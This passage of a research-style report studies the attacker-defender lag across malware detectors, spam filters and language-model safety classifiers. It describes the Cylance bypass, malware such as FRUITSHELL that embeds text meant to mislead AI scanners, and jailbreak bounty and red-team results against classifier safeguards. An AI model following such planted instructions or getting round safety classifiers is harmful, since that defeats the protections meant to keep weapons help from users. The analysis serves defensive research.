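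Pendlebury and colleagues plotted F1 for each of the 24 test months and condensed each curve into a single number, the area under time:

AUT = [F1 in month 1 / 2 + F1 in months 2 to 23 + F1 in month 24 / 2] / 23

AUT is the average monthly score, with the first and last months given half weight. It was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used DREBIN's features. DREBIN did better than the network for the first few months and worse after that. AUT does not show how quickly a detector decays, since one that drops to 0.58 at once and stays there has the same AUT as one that declines steadily from 0.90 to 0.26. The last three months had fewer apps, which contributed to a drop at the end.

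Retraining every month recovered much of the loss. The middle rows below show the results if analysts labeled only the apps the detector was least sure about.

| Apps added to the training data each month | Labels needed over 24 months | DREBIN's AUT | MaMaDroid's AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| The 1% least certain | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| The 10% least certain | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
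| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The researchers cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, 709 labels take about nine days and 71,988 take about 900 days. The first few hundred labels are therefore worth far more than the rest. Even full retraining, however, did not bring DREBIN back to 0.91.

### Newer results on Windows files

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and again found that scores could fall by up to half under realistic conditions. They also looked at Windows programs and PDF files, where drift was less pronounced.

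The EMBER2024 results fit this. Joyce and colleagues trained their detector on a year of files, mostly Windows programs, and tested it on files from the next 12 weeks. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 94.5% of the malware. Pendlebury and colleagues' test period was two years, which partly explains the difference between the two studies' results.

The detector did worse on 6,315 malicious files that all of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal had missed at first. The chance that a random malicious file got a lower score than a random harmless one was 0.3% in the ordinary test and 4.6% for these files, about 15 times as high. (Another figure in the paper puts the ordinary chance at 0.5%.)

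Joyce and colleagues prefer a measure that averages precision over different thresholds. It was 0.997 in the ordinary test, 0.90 for malware from 75 families absent from the training data, and 0.57 for the files that every product had missed. Precision falls when malware is rarer, and malware made up half the files in the ordinary test but only about 1% in the new-family test and 2% in the missed-file test, so these numbers are not directly comparable. The missed files still seem harder to detect than the new families, because precision was lower for them even though malware made up a larger share of their test.

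### Deliberate evasion and ordinary change

Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate evasion as the worst case of concept drift, but most of the decay they measured probably had other causes. DREBIN and MaMaDroid were research systems, so malware writers had little reason to study them. New versions of Android brought new functions, which both honest and criminal programmers could use, and new malware families appeared. Some malware writers may have changed their code to get past Google's checks or antivirus products, and so affected DREBIN too, but we can't tell these causes apart from the fall in F1 alone.

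Researchers could separate the effects of evasion from those of ordinary changes in software by training two similar detectors, releasing one and keeping the other private. If the public detector's recall fell from 90% to 60% over a year while the private one's fell from 90% to 75%, ordinary change would account for 15 percentage points of the public detector's drop and evasion for the other 15. This method would underestimate evasion, because some changes that beat the public detector would also beat the private one. If a detector starts producing more false positives on new harmless programs, ordinary change is the likely reason, because the developers of those programs are not trying to evade it.

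### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, the Australian company Skylight Cyber showed that a commercial learned detector could be very easy to evade. Its researchers appended harmless strings from a video game to malware without changing the malicious code. CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product owned by BlackBerry, then missed almost 90% of 384 malicious programs, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85% and says that Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. Even at 50%, an unskilled attacker would need only two attempts on average.

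The trick resembles adding good words to spam. The CERT Coordination Center says it worked because Cylance's model relied too much on particular details, as Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter did.

BlackBerry (2019) disputed Skylight's claim to have found a universal bypass and said the technique defeated one component of the product in certain circumstances. Its response had three parts:

- It added checks for tampering to the program that extracts features from a file.
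- It changed the model to detect when some features had too much influence.
- It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

BlackBerry's *bypass remediation independently validated* (2019) reports that the company later asked SE Labs, an independent testing organisation, to examine the updated product.

The patch began reaching customers on 21 July, three days after Skylight published its findings. That is a short defender lag if measured from publication, but the weakness was older, and nobody has established whether criminals had already used it. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the particular strings and make similar tricks harder to find, but doubted it would stop all such tricks, because attackers could almost certainly still exploit the remaining features.

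### Whether attackers need sophisticated methods

Much academic work on evasion uses gradients. A gradient shows how much each small change to a file would lower the detector's score for it, so an attacker can pick the most useful changes. To calculate it, he needs the detector's internal numbers or a similar model of his own. He could instead make random changes and keep the ones that lower the score. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which tests a gradient attack, acknowledges that real attackers might use random changes.

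In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers in practice use simple tactics. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers had used for decades, according to their slides.

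They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams modified phishing pages to evade a detector they could not inspect, using as few test submissions as possible. The winning team needed 320 submissions but was the last to finish. The third-place team needed 608 but finished before all the others. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of gradient methods. A criminal might prefer the third-place team's result, because saving time may matter more to him than avoiding 288 extra submissions.

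Real detectors also have defences around the learned model. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, and the first layers were meant to stop attackers from sending large numbers of test messages. The detector also did not respond instantly, so attackers could not easily tell which change had mattered.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks on machine-learning systems and concludes that many were not malicious attacks on an unwilling organisation. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors, but relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this claim.

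There is good evidence that simple methods are common, but much weaker evidence that attackers never use sophisticated ones. The 9,000 phishing pages were ones the detector could not classify with confidence. A successful gradient attack might have led it to classify a page as harmless with high confidence, which would have kept the page out of the sample. EMBER2024 has a similar gap. It labels a file as harmless if no antivirus product detects it at least 30 days after its first submission, so malware that still evaded every product would be labeled harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues say on a conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients but that nobody can yet prove it.

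It may not be possible to tell from a finished file whether its author used gradients or random trials. Records of the author's tests, like the logs Trend Micro kept of Scan4You's customers, would be better evidence. Without such records, the best guide is how much work each method takes. A criminal who can evade a detector by appending strings from a game has little reason to build a copy of the detector, but an intelligence service that needs to get one file past one well-defended target might find the extra work worthwhile.

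### Malware that uses language models

Malware writers can now have a language model rewrite their code, or they can program the malware to request the rewrite itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes five programs that use language models or contain text aimed at them.

| Program | What is new about it | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Has Google's Gemini model rewrite its code | Experimental |
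| PROMPTLOCK | Has a model write ransomware scripts as it runs | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Has a model write commands that collect documents | Seen in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools on the victim's computer to look for passwords and other secrets | Seen in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | Contains text meant to mislead AI-based security systems | Seen in operations |

The report's summary says attackers are using AI-enabled malware in active operations, which is true of three of its five examples. PROMPTFLUX, the only one of the five designed to rewrite itself, was still in development. Google found it in early June 2025. Its developer had limited its calls to Gemini and, in one version, had disabled the function that replaced the old code. It could not yet break into a computer or network, and Google shut down the accounts and other resources behind it.

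One version of PROMPTFLUX was meant to have Gemini rewrite the entire program every hour, but Google does not report that any rewritten copy got past an antivirus product. Hourly rewriting would not be especially fast, since servers that repack malware for each victim already produce new files more often. A language model might make deeper changes than a packer does, which could matter more against a learned detector than against a hash.

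The design also has weaknesses. Each new version has to keep the harmless program it installs as a decoy, the instructions for the next rewrite and the password for Gemini. A scanner could look for these, although the rewriting might disguise them. The malware also has to contact Google, which can cancel the password.

PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google saw querying a language model in a live operation. APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. The program requested commands from an open model hosted by Hugging Face and ran whatever the model returned. A signature could therefore match the fixed requests in the file, but not the commands, which the file didn't contain.

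### Text aimed at AI scanners

FRUITSHELL, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer, targets security products that use a language model to judge what a suspicious program does. The model receives both its instructions and the program's contents as text, so an attacker can add sentences to the program in the hope that the model will treat them as instructions. A detector like the one in EMBER2024 would not follow them, because it only measures features of the file.

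Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that FRUITSHELL's text was meant to get past such products, but does not say whether it ever did. The text may even help defenders, because an instruction for an AI analyst to ignore a file is rare in ordinary software, just as "p1lls" is rare in ordinary email. A scanner can search for such instructions before any language model reads the program, though it would need exceptions for security tools and research files that include them as examples.

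None of these studies or reports measures a shorter attacker lag due to language models. To find out whether models shorten the lag, researchers would need to compare malware made with and without them. Companies that host the models could supply some of the dates. If malware calls a model to rewrite itself, the host's logs record when each request arrived, so investigators could date the new version far more precisely than from a file that turns up on VirusTotal days later.

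## Safety classifiers on AI models

Companies that host language models try to stop people from using them to build weapons or attack computers. They train the models to refuse requests for such help, but users can sometimes get an answer with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around that training. Some companies therefore add safety classifiers, which screen the requests to a model and its answers.

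Like a learned spam filter, a safety classifier scores a text and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold that the user can't see. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate questions from chemistry students and vaccine researchers. Anyone with an account can test prompts against the classifier, just as spammers tested messages on Hotmail.

### Training from written rules

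Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system that the AI company Anthropic built for its Claude models. It starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, but recipes for mustard gas are not. The researchers train the classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, with harmless and harmful answers.
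2. Programs translate and reword these examples and put some of them into the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model writes further attacks.
4. The researchers train one classifier on requests and another on answers, adding harmless text from contractors to reduce false positives.

When a new threat appears, the researchers can add a rule and generate examples immediately, whereas the operator of a spam filter has to wait for the spam to arrive. Outsiders also have little chance to poison this training data directly, though someone could have poisoned the language model that the developer uses to build the classifier.

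The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate is too high. One high estimate is enough, so the researchers gradually change what they train on:

training estimate = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

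The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the third counts as 0.3 at the start of training and 0.7 at the end. Using the highest estimate from the beginning could have made training unstable.

### Two months of paid attacks

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of prohibited questions in a field. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs detailed help with many steps. If he has a 60% chance of getting that help at each of ten steps, his chance of getting it at all ten is 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because it works at nearly every step.

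About 183 people actively tried to jailbreak a model protected by a prototype safety classifier, spending an estimated 4,720 hours over two months. A jailbreak that got the model to answer ten prohibited questions could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports submitted showed answers to all ten questions, and nine showed answers to more than six.

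Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the scoring, so their answers were less useful than their scores suggest. One report appeared completely successful only because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it too strict to use. For a more practical version, the researchers expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. In tests with computer-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

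Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

The 86% is high partly because the researchers removed prompts that failed even against a model without safety training. In a random sample of prompts from the paid test, only 14% succeeded without classifiers and 0.5% with the prototype. The researchers think testers changed the meaning of many questions while trying to get past the classifiers, so even an unprotected model gave no harmful answer.

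### A week of public attempts

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The challenge drew 339 people, who spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

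This gives an attacker lag of about five days, close to the week that spammers needed at Hotmail. But Anthropic did not announce prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 until 5 February, so some of the delay may reflect a lack of incentive. The company also left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow instructions for a weapon to find out whether they worked.

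The lag in days also depends on how many people are trying to bypass the classifier. One person working full time would take about two years to put in the 3,700 hours.

### A cheaper successor

Further tests showed that examining only one side of the conversation was a weakness of both the input and output classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which examines the answer together with the request. This took more compute, so they added a small classifier that first screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones.

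In the final version, a probe does the first screening. The probe is a simple formula that calculates a score from numbers the language model has already produced while writing its answer, so it costs almost nothing to run. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

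The probe and classifier scores are log-odds, like those in a naive Bayes spam filter. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65. Combining them works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

The researchers paid testers to attack each version with eight questions. They counted a weakness as high-risk if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

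| Version | High-risk weaknesses found | Test queries | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

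The added computation fell sharply, and Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it at about 1% for the final version. The improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few weaknesses. At the first version's rate, they would have found an average of 3.7 in 198,000 queries, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

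Anthropic also reports 87% fewer refusals than with the original system, based on comparing 0.05% with the uncertain 0.38% from the 2025 sample. Refusals fell by about a third from the first version in the table, and both intermediate versions had lower refusal rates than the final one.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Testers in the bounty programme had found none for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme later found one, with considerable effort and automated tools. Finding no universal jailbreak in one programme is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

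### Government tests of several developers' models

Specialists at the British government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025.

The institute compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first for questions about biological misuse and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second, about 40 times as long. The first attack used a jailbreak that was already public, so only the longer time includes the work of inventing one. If someone published the new jailbreak, the next attacker might need only minutes to jailbreak the second system, until the developer blocked the method.

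The institute does not name the systems. If they came from different developers, the difference may reflect how much each company invested in its safeguards as well as any progress over the six months. Some other recent systems still failed against simple, widely available jailbreaks. The institute also found models much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biological misuse.

More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them.

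### Updating a classifier from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume that some jailbreaks will succeed and ask how well a developer can block them afterwards. They point out that people have publicly broken even advanced defences within hours of release.

In the experiment, the defender saw one successful example of each of several kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each kind, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers retrained an input classifier on these imitations and harmless prompts. On average across three language models, this reduced the success rate of the same kinds of attack by 99.6%, and that of variants the classifier had not been trained on by 93.6%.

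Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used the most imitations. They also had a language model write text patterns to block the attacks, much like antivirus signatures. These patterns worked well against those attacks but considerably worse against variants.

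The researchers had chosen the variants in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how well the updated classifier would work against an attacker who studied it and adapted. They acknowledge that attackers who know the method might find ways to exploit it. For example, an attacker could try to poison the retraining by sending jailbreaks that resemble harmless requests, hoping that the retrained classifier would block the harmless requests too.

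The experiment counts examples instead of hours, so it does not measure defender lag. It also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. If most of that lag is spent noticing jailbreaks, faster updates will barely shorten it, as may have been true of antivirus signatures.

### Protections on current models

Developers now combine classifiers with other measures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists bounties, searches for widely available universal jailbreaks, and fixes for the jailbreaks the company finds. It rates the risk that Anthropic's models will help people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

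Anthropic exempts some customers from the classifiers after checking them by hand. It also pays outside companies to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked login details. A criminal with a stolen exempt account would not need a jailbreak. Spammers on Facebook similarly turned to stolen accounts when their fake ones stopped working.

OpenAI also has a bounty programme for universal jailbreaks, according to the GPT-5.5 system card (the safety report published with the model), which thezvi quotes in *GPT 5.5*. In the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophe to be low "given our current mitigations", so its judgement depends partly on the safeguards continuing to work.

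Developers also keep adjusting what they block. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 let every user search source code for security flaws but block the same search in compiled programs. Programmers often need to check their own source code, so blocking those requests would cause many false positives. Attackers are more likely to have only the compiled program.

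### What the tests timed

Anthropic measured refusals and compute use on real traffic. The attack times come from people invited or employed by a company or government to find weaknesses.

| Test | Attackers | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public challenge | Members of the public, with prizes | First complete success on the sixth day | Calendar time |
| Cunningham and colleagues' final version | Paid testers | One high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours to find | Working time |
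| AI Security Institute's two systems | Government experts | 10 minutes and more than 7 hours | Working time |
| Peng and colleagues' experiment | Automated attacks | Large reduction after one example of each kind | Number of examples |

None of these figures measures how long attackers or defenders took to respond to each other in actual criminal use. Working time is also hard to convert into such a lag, because seven hours of work could take an expert one day or an amateur several weeks of evenings. A novice would probably need far longer than the institute's experts.

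### How far the comparison with spam goes

Much of the adaptation cycle looks the same as it does for spam and phishing. Attackers reuse published jailbreaks, as phishers reuse kits, and can easily vary them. Developers respond by retraining. An attacker can also switch to a less protected model, much as spammers move to the least protected channel.

Evasion can also damage what the attacker wants to deliver, as happened with image spam. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that disguised the text. The gap between the two jailbreaks worries them because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage.

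The provider of a hosted model can watch attackers much more closely than the developers of SpamAssassin could. Participants in the public challenge averaged nearly 900 exchanges each. In ordinary use, Anthropic could investigate an account that kept setting off the classifiers, then ban it or update the classifiers. Unlike malware writers, who used scanning services such as Scan4You, these attackers also have no private copy to test against. They can still spread their tests over many accounts, and a jailbreak that works on the first attempt might never attract attention.

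A spam filter that misses 1% of messages is a good one, but a safety classifier could fail badly by missing one conversation that helps someone make a weapon. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response better suited to misuse where each failure does little harm, or where the attacker needs many exchanges, giving the developer time to intervene.

The comparison with spam filters does not hold for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model so that anyone can run it. Spammers could download SpamAssassin too, but the owner of a mail server ran his own copy and could update it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model controls the whole system and can switch off a separate classifier, cheaply remove the model's training to refuse, and ignore every later correction, so defenders can never catch up on that copy.

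The AI Security Institute still sees value in protecting the most capable hosted models, because this can delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. It calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and others can prepare. At the end of 2025, it estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists and developers release open models without effective safeguards, even a perfect classifier on a hosted model would delay access to a dangerous ability by only about four to eight months.

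## What sets how fast attackers respond

Some attackers in these cases changed their methods within hours, while others kept the same ones for years. Most of them wanted money, so a simple calculation explains much of the difference. Releasing a variant pays when

revenue per undetected day × expected undetected days > cost of making the variant

Researchers can estimate all three quantities for spam because they got inside two of the botnets that sent it.

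### What spam earned

Storm's operators used it, one of the largest spamming botnets in 2007, to advertise an online pharmacy, among other things. In March and April 2008, researchers at two University of California campuses measured how much the pharmacy spam sold. Storm's operators sent instructions to their spamming machines through other infected computers, and the researchers ran eight of these relays. They changed the links in the instructions that passed through so that the spam led to their own copy of the pharmacy's site. Visitors could fill a shopping basket but got an error message at the checkout, and the researchers counted everyone who reached that point as a buyer.

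| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses the bots were told to write to | 347.6 million |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |

The 28 shopping baskets totaled $2,731.88. The researchers thought they had seen about 1.5% of Storm, so the whole campaign would have sold about $9,500 on each active day. With so few buyers, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from roughly $6,300 to $13,700. Some of the 28 also might not have paid.

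The spammer kept only part of this. Storm seems to have worked for SpamIt, an affiliate program that ran the shop and paid spammers a commission on the sales they brought in. Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues report in *The Underground Economy of Spam* that SpamIt paid 40%, so the spammer's share would have been about $3,800 a day.

Stone-Gross and colleagues studied Cutwail, a botnet whose owners rented it to other spammers. In August 2010 they persuaded hosting companies to shut down more than 20 of its control servers and obtained the data from 16 of them. The records went back to June 2009 and showed 1.7 trillion attempted messages, of which mail servers had accepted 517 billion. The researchers used prices from a copy of Spamdot.biz, a private forum for spammers, to estimate the owners' profit at $1.7 million to $4.2 million.

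The lower figure looks more like income than profit. The forum listed a botnet that could send 100 million messages a day for $10,000 a month, or about $3.33 per million messages. At that rate, 517 billion messages would bring in $1.7 million. Smaller orders cost $100 to $500 per million. At $100, the same messages would have brought in $52 million, so the estimate depends heavily on how many customers got the bulk rate.

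*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that the spam industry grossed about $200 million a year worldwide and that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion, about 100 times as much. The revenue figure draws on infiltration studies like these two, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

### The calculation with real prices

A newly infected computer is the variant whose value is easiest to estimate, because its address is not yet on blocklists. Cutwail's bots checked several blocklists and reported the results to their owners, who therefore knew how long a new bot stayed unlisted. Blocklists had listed 13% of new bots after one hour, 46% after three, 75% after six and 90% after about 18. Interpolating between these points, a new bot was unlisted for an average of about six hours in its first day.

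Storm's pharmacy spam brought in about $33 in sales per million accepted messages, or $13.20 for a spammer on a 40% commission. One Cutwail customer's bots each delivered about 50,000 messages a day. At Storm's rate of sales, such a bot would earn its spammer 66 cents a day, or 2.75 cents an hour. The table compares this with the forum's prices for infected computers.

| Location of the computer | Price | Clean time needed to recover the price | Pays with 6 clean hours | With 3 hours | With 1 hour |
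|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 1.3 cents | 28 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Europe | 3.5 cents | 76 minutes | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States | 12.5 cents | 4.5 hours | Yes | No | No |

Halving a bot's clean time, the period before it is blocklisted, has the same effect as doubling its price. Either change would make American bots unprofitable, but Asian bots would stay profitable unless defenders listed them in under half an hour. This may be one reason 38% of Cutwail's bots were in India. Stone-Gross and colleagues suggest that the low price attracted the botnet's owners, and found that bots from nearly all regions sent spam about equally well.

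The example combines one botnet's sales with another's prices two years later, and the results vary widely between customers. The least productive Cutwail customer got only about 2,600 messages a day from each bot. At that rate, even an Asian bot would need nine hours off blocklists. Storm's earnings per message are also averaged over clean and blocklisted bots, so a clean bot probably earned more.

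### What feedback is worth

Testing lets an attacker discard variants that don't work before paying to send them. Cutwail's owners ran a copy of SpamAssassin on their control servers so that customers could keep adjusting a message until it passed. Storm's users seem to have tested too. For *Spamcraft*, Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues monitored Storm's spam instructions for most of a year and found nine mailings with far shorter address lists than the rest, which they took to be tests of whether the mail got through.

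Suppose each variant has a probability p of getting past the filter, and the attacker keeps trying until one does. His average cost is

with testing: (cost of a variant + cost of a test) / p + cost of one mailing

without testing: (cost of a variant + cost of one mailing) / p

An attacker might pay $15 for a variant and 15 cents to test it, the low-end crypting and scanning prices in the malware trade, and $100 to send a million messages. If each variant has a 20% chance of getting past the filter (an invented figure), he spends an average of about $176 per successful mailing with testing and $575 without. An attacker who can't test therefore has to earn more than three times as much from the variant that works, mostly because he has also paid for four failed mailings.

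A defender can also feed the attacker false information. Spammers use the error codes their bots receive to remove invalid addresses from their lists. *Master of Puppets* (2015) describes a proposal by Stringhini and colleagues that mail servers tell detected bots that real addresses do not exist. If a spammer believes the reply, he deletes a potential customer's address. If he stops believing such replies, he has to keep invalid addresses, which already caused 53% of Cutwail's delivery errors. But if the server mistakes a legitimate sender for a bot, that sender might give up on a correct address.

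### Why some layers cost more to change

Spammers can reword a message at almost no cost. The Storm botnet's software reworded messages automatically by picking words from long lists, so the pharmacy campaign needed only ten basic message texts in 241 days. Ramachandran and Feamster, in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, call the cost of evading content filters "negligible" and argue that it is much harder to change the network a message comes from. They collected more than 10 million spam messages over 18 months, from August 2004, at a domain with no real users. Most of the spam came from a few regions of the internet's address space, so a filter could be stricter with mail from those regions.

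They also found that about three-quarters of the bots were active for less than two minutes, and they expected blocklists of single addresses to become much less effective. The later figures for Cutwail suggest that the decline was smaller than they feared, since most new bots were on a blocklist within hours. A bot that sent mail to their domain for two minutes may have spent the rest of the day sending mail elsewhere, which would have given blocklist operators many chances to detect it.

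Spammers also had to keep paying for the web domains in their messages. Storm's pharmacy campaign went through 557 domains, about 2.3 a day. The spammer earned perhaps $3,800 a day, so he could have paid about $1,600 per domain before losing money, many times the price of an ordinary registration. Blocklisting domains within minutes therefore made him replace them often but could not make replacing them unprofitable.

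Banks were much harder to replace. A shop that sells to the public needs a bank to accept card payments for it. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) used three months of spam and more than 100 test purchases to trace everything a spam-advertised shop depends on. It found that a handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the drugs, replica goods and software that spam advertised. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) places the three in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis. Virus Bulletin says spammers rarely changed banks, because of the cost, but doubts that closing the three would end spam.

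Losing a bank also does more damage than losing some mail. In a talk, Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, broke down an affiliate program's revenue into 70.8% direct costs, 12.8% indirect costs and 16.3% profit. He also put affiliates' commissions at 25% to 60% (Savage, 2013). If direct costs rise and fall with sales and indirect costs stay the same, such a program can lose about 56% of its sales before it makes a loss. A better spam filter might not reduce sales that much, but a shop that can't accept cards loses nearly all its sales at once.

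### What sellers did after losing a bank

*Priceless*, by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, examines attempts to cut off these payments. An investigator buys something from the shop to find out which account takes the money, then complains to Visa or MasterCard. Savage told Krebs on Security (2012) that one software company pursued the banks behind pirated programs so thoroughly that it shut down almost the whole trade "overnight". He said it happened so fast that sellers at first had no idea what was going on.

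Some of them survived by dropping that company's products. With this substitution they lost a popular brand but did not need a new bank. The method is limited because a brand owner who complains only about his own goods leaves the seller free to offer another firm's, although Savage said that this company went after other firms' products too. In mid-2011 Visa changed its rules to class drug sales explicitly as high risk, which put pressure on online pharmacies whether or not a brand owner complained.

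"Overnight" describes how quickly the defence worked, not how long the surviving sellers took to recover. Test purchases could show when the sellers recovered, but sellers learned to block them. In *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy reports that rogue payment processors used a form of cloaking to turn away investigators while letting real customers pay. They combined ordinary fraud checks with blacklists that they shared among themselves. An investigator whose order fails may therefore wrongly conclude that the shop has lost its bank.

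Screening out investigators' orders also gives the seller a false positive problem. Suppose investigators place one in every 1,000 orders and the seller's filter wrongly refuses 2% of real customers. He then loses about 20 sales for each investigator he stops. That is worth it if a single complaint can close the account, but the defenders have still cost him those sales.

### The market for fake Twitter accounts

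Many spammers on social networks buy accounts in bulk from merchants who specialise in creating them. In 2013, Kurt Thomas and colleagues reported that they had bought accounts from 27 merchants over ten months and used them to build a detector. It identified several million other accounts, and Twitter then disabled 95% of those.

The researchers immediately placed new orders, and about 90% of the accounts they received had already been suspended. When they ordered again two weeks later, 54% had been suspended.

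The share of purchased accounts that worked had risen from 10% right after the purge to 46% two weeks later. If prices stayed the same, the cost of each working account fell from ten times the list price to 2.2 times. The merchants' attacker lag for a partial recovery was therefore at most two weeks. It isn't clear whether they had found ways around the detector or had simply replaced their old stock with new accounts that Twitter had not checked yet. The second explanation would make the recovery much less impressive, because another run of the same detector would have caught the new accounts.

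### One evasion for many buyers

A merchant who finds a way around Twitter's checks can sell the result to all his customers. The same is true of someone who improves a botnet's software or a phishing kit. If n customers use the improvement, it pays when

n × revenue per customer per undetected day × undetected days > cost of making the variant

A hypothetical change that costs $5,000 and brings each spammer an extra $100 a day for ten days would lose money for one spammer but make money for six who shared the cost. The Cutwail botnet had at least nine customers, none of whom had to know how filters worked. They could adjust nearly every part of a message through a web page, consult a manual and contact a support team.

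Sharing a botnet also exposes many spammers to the same risk. *Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab* found that a handful of botnets sent most of the spam its researchers received. A defender who learns to recognise one botnet's software can therefore catch mail from many spammers, and disabling the botnet's servers interrupts them all. Stone-Gross and colleagues found 30 of Cutwail's servers by searching a malware database for the distinctive way the bots communicated with them.

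Such interruptions were usually short. An earlier attempt to shut down Cutwail in 2010 reduced spam for several weeks. The owners rebuilt it again after the August operation, and the following year it was the world's second-largest botnet, with about 100,000 bots, according to Dark Reading. At the forum's prices, replacing all 100,000 with computers in Asia would have cost about $1,300, probably less than the owners earned in a day, which helps explain why the interruptions were short.

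### Why some attackers never adapt

The calculation so far assumes that a blocked attack earns nothing. Usually it still earns something, and then only the difference matters:

(daily revenue from the variant − daily revenue from the old version) × undetected days > cost of making the variant

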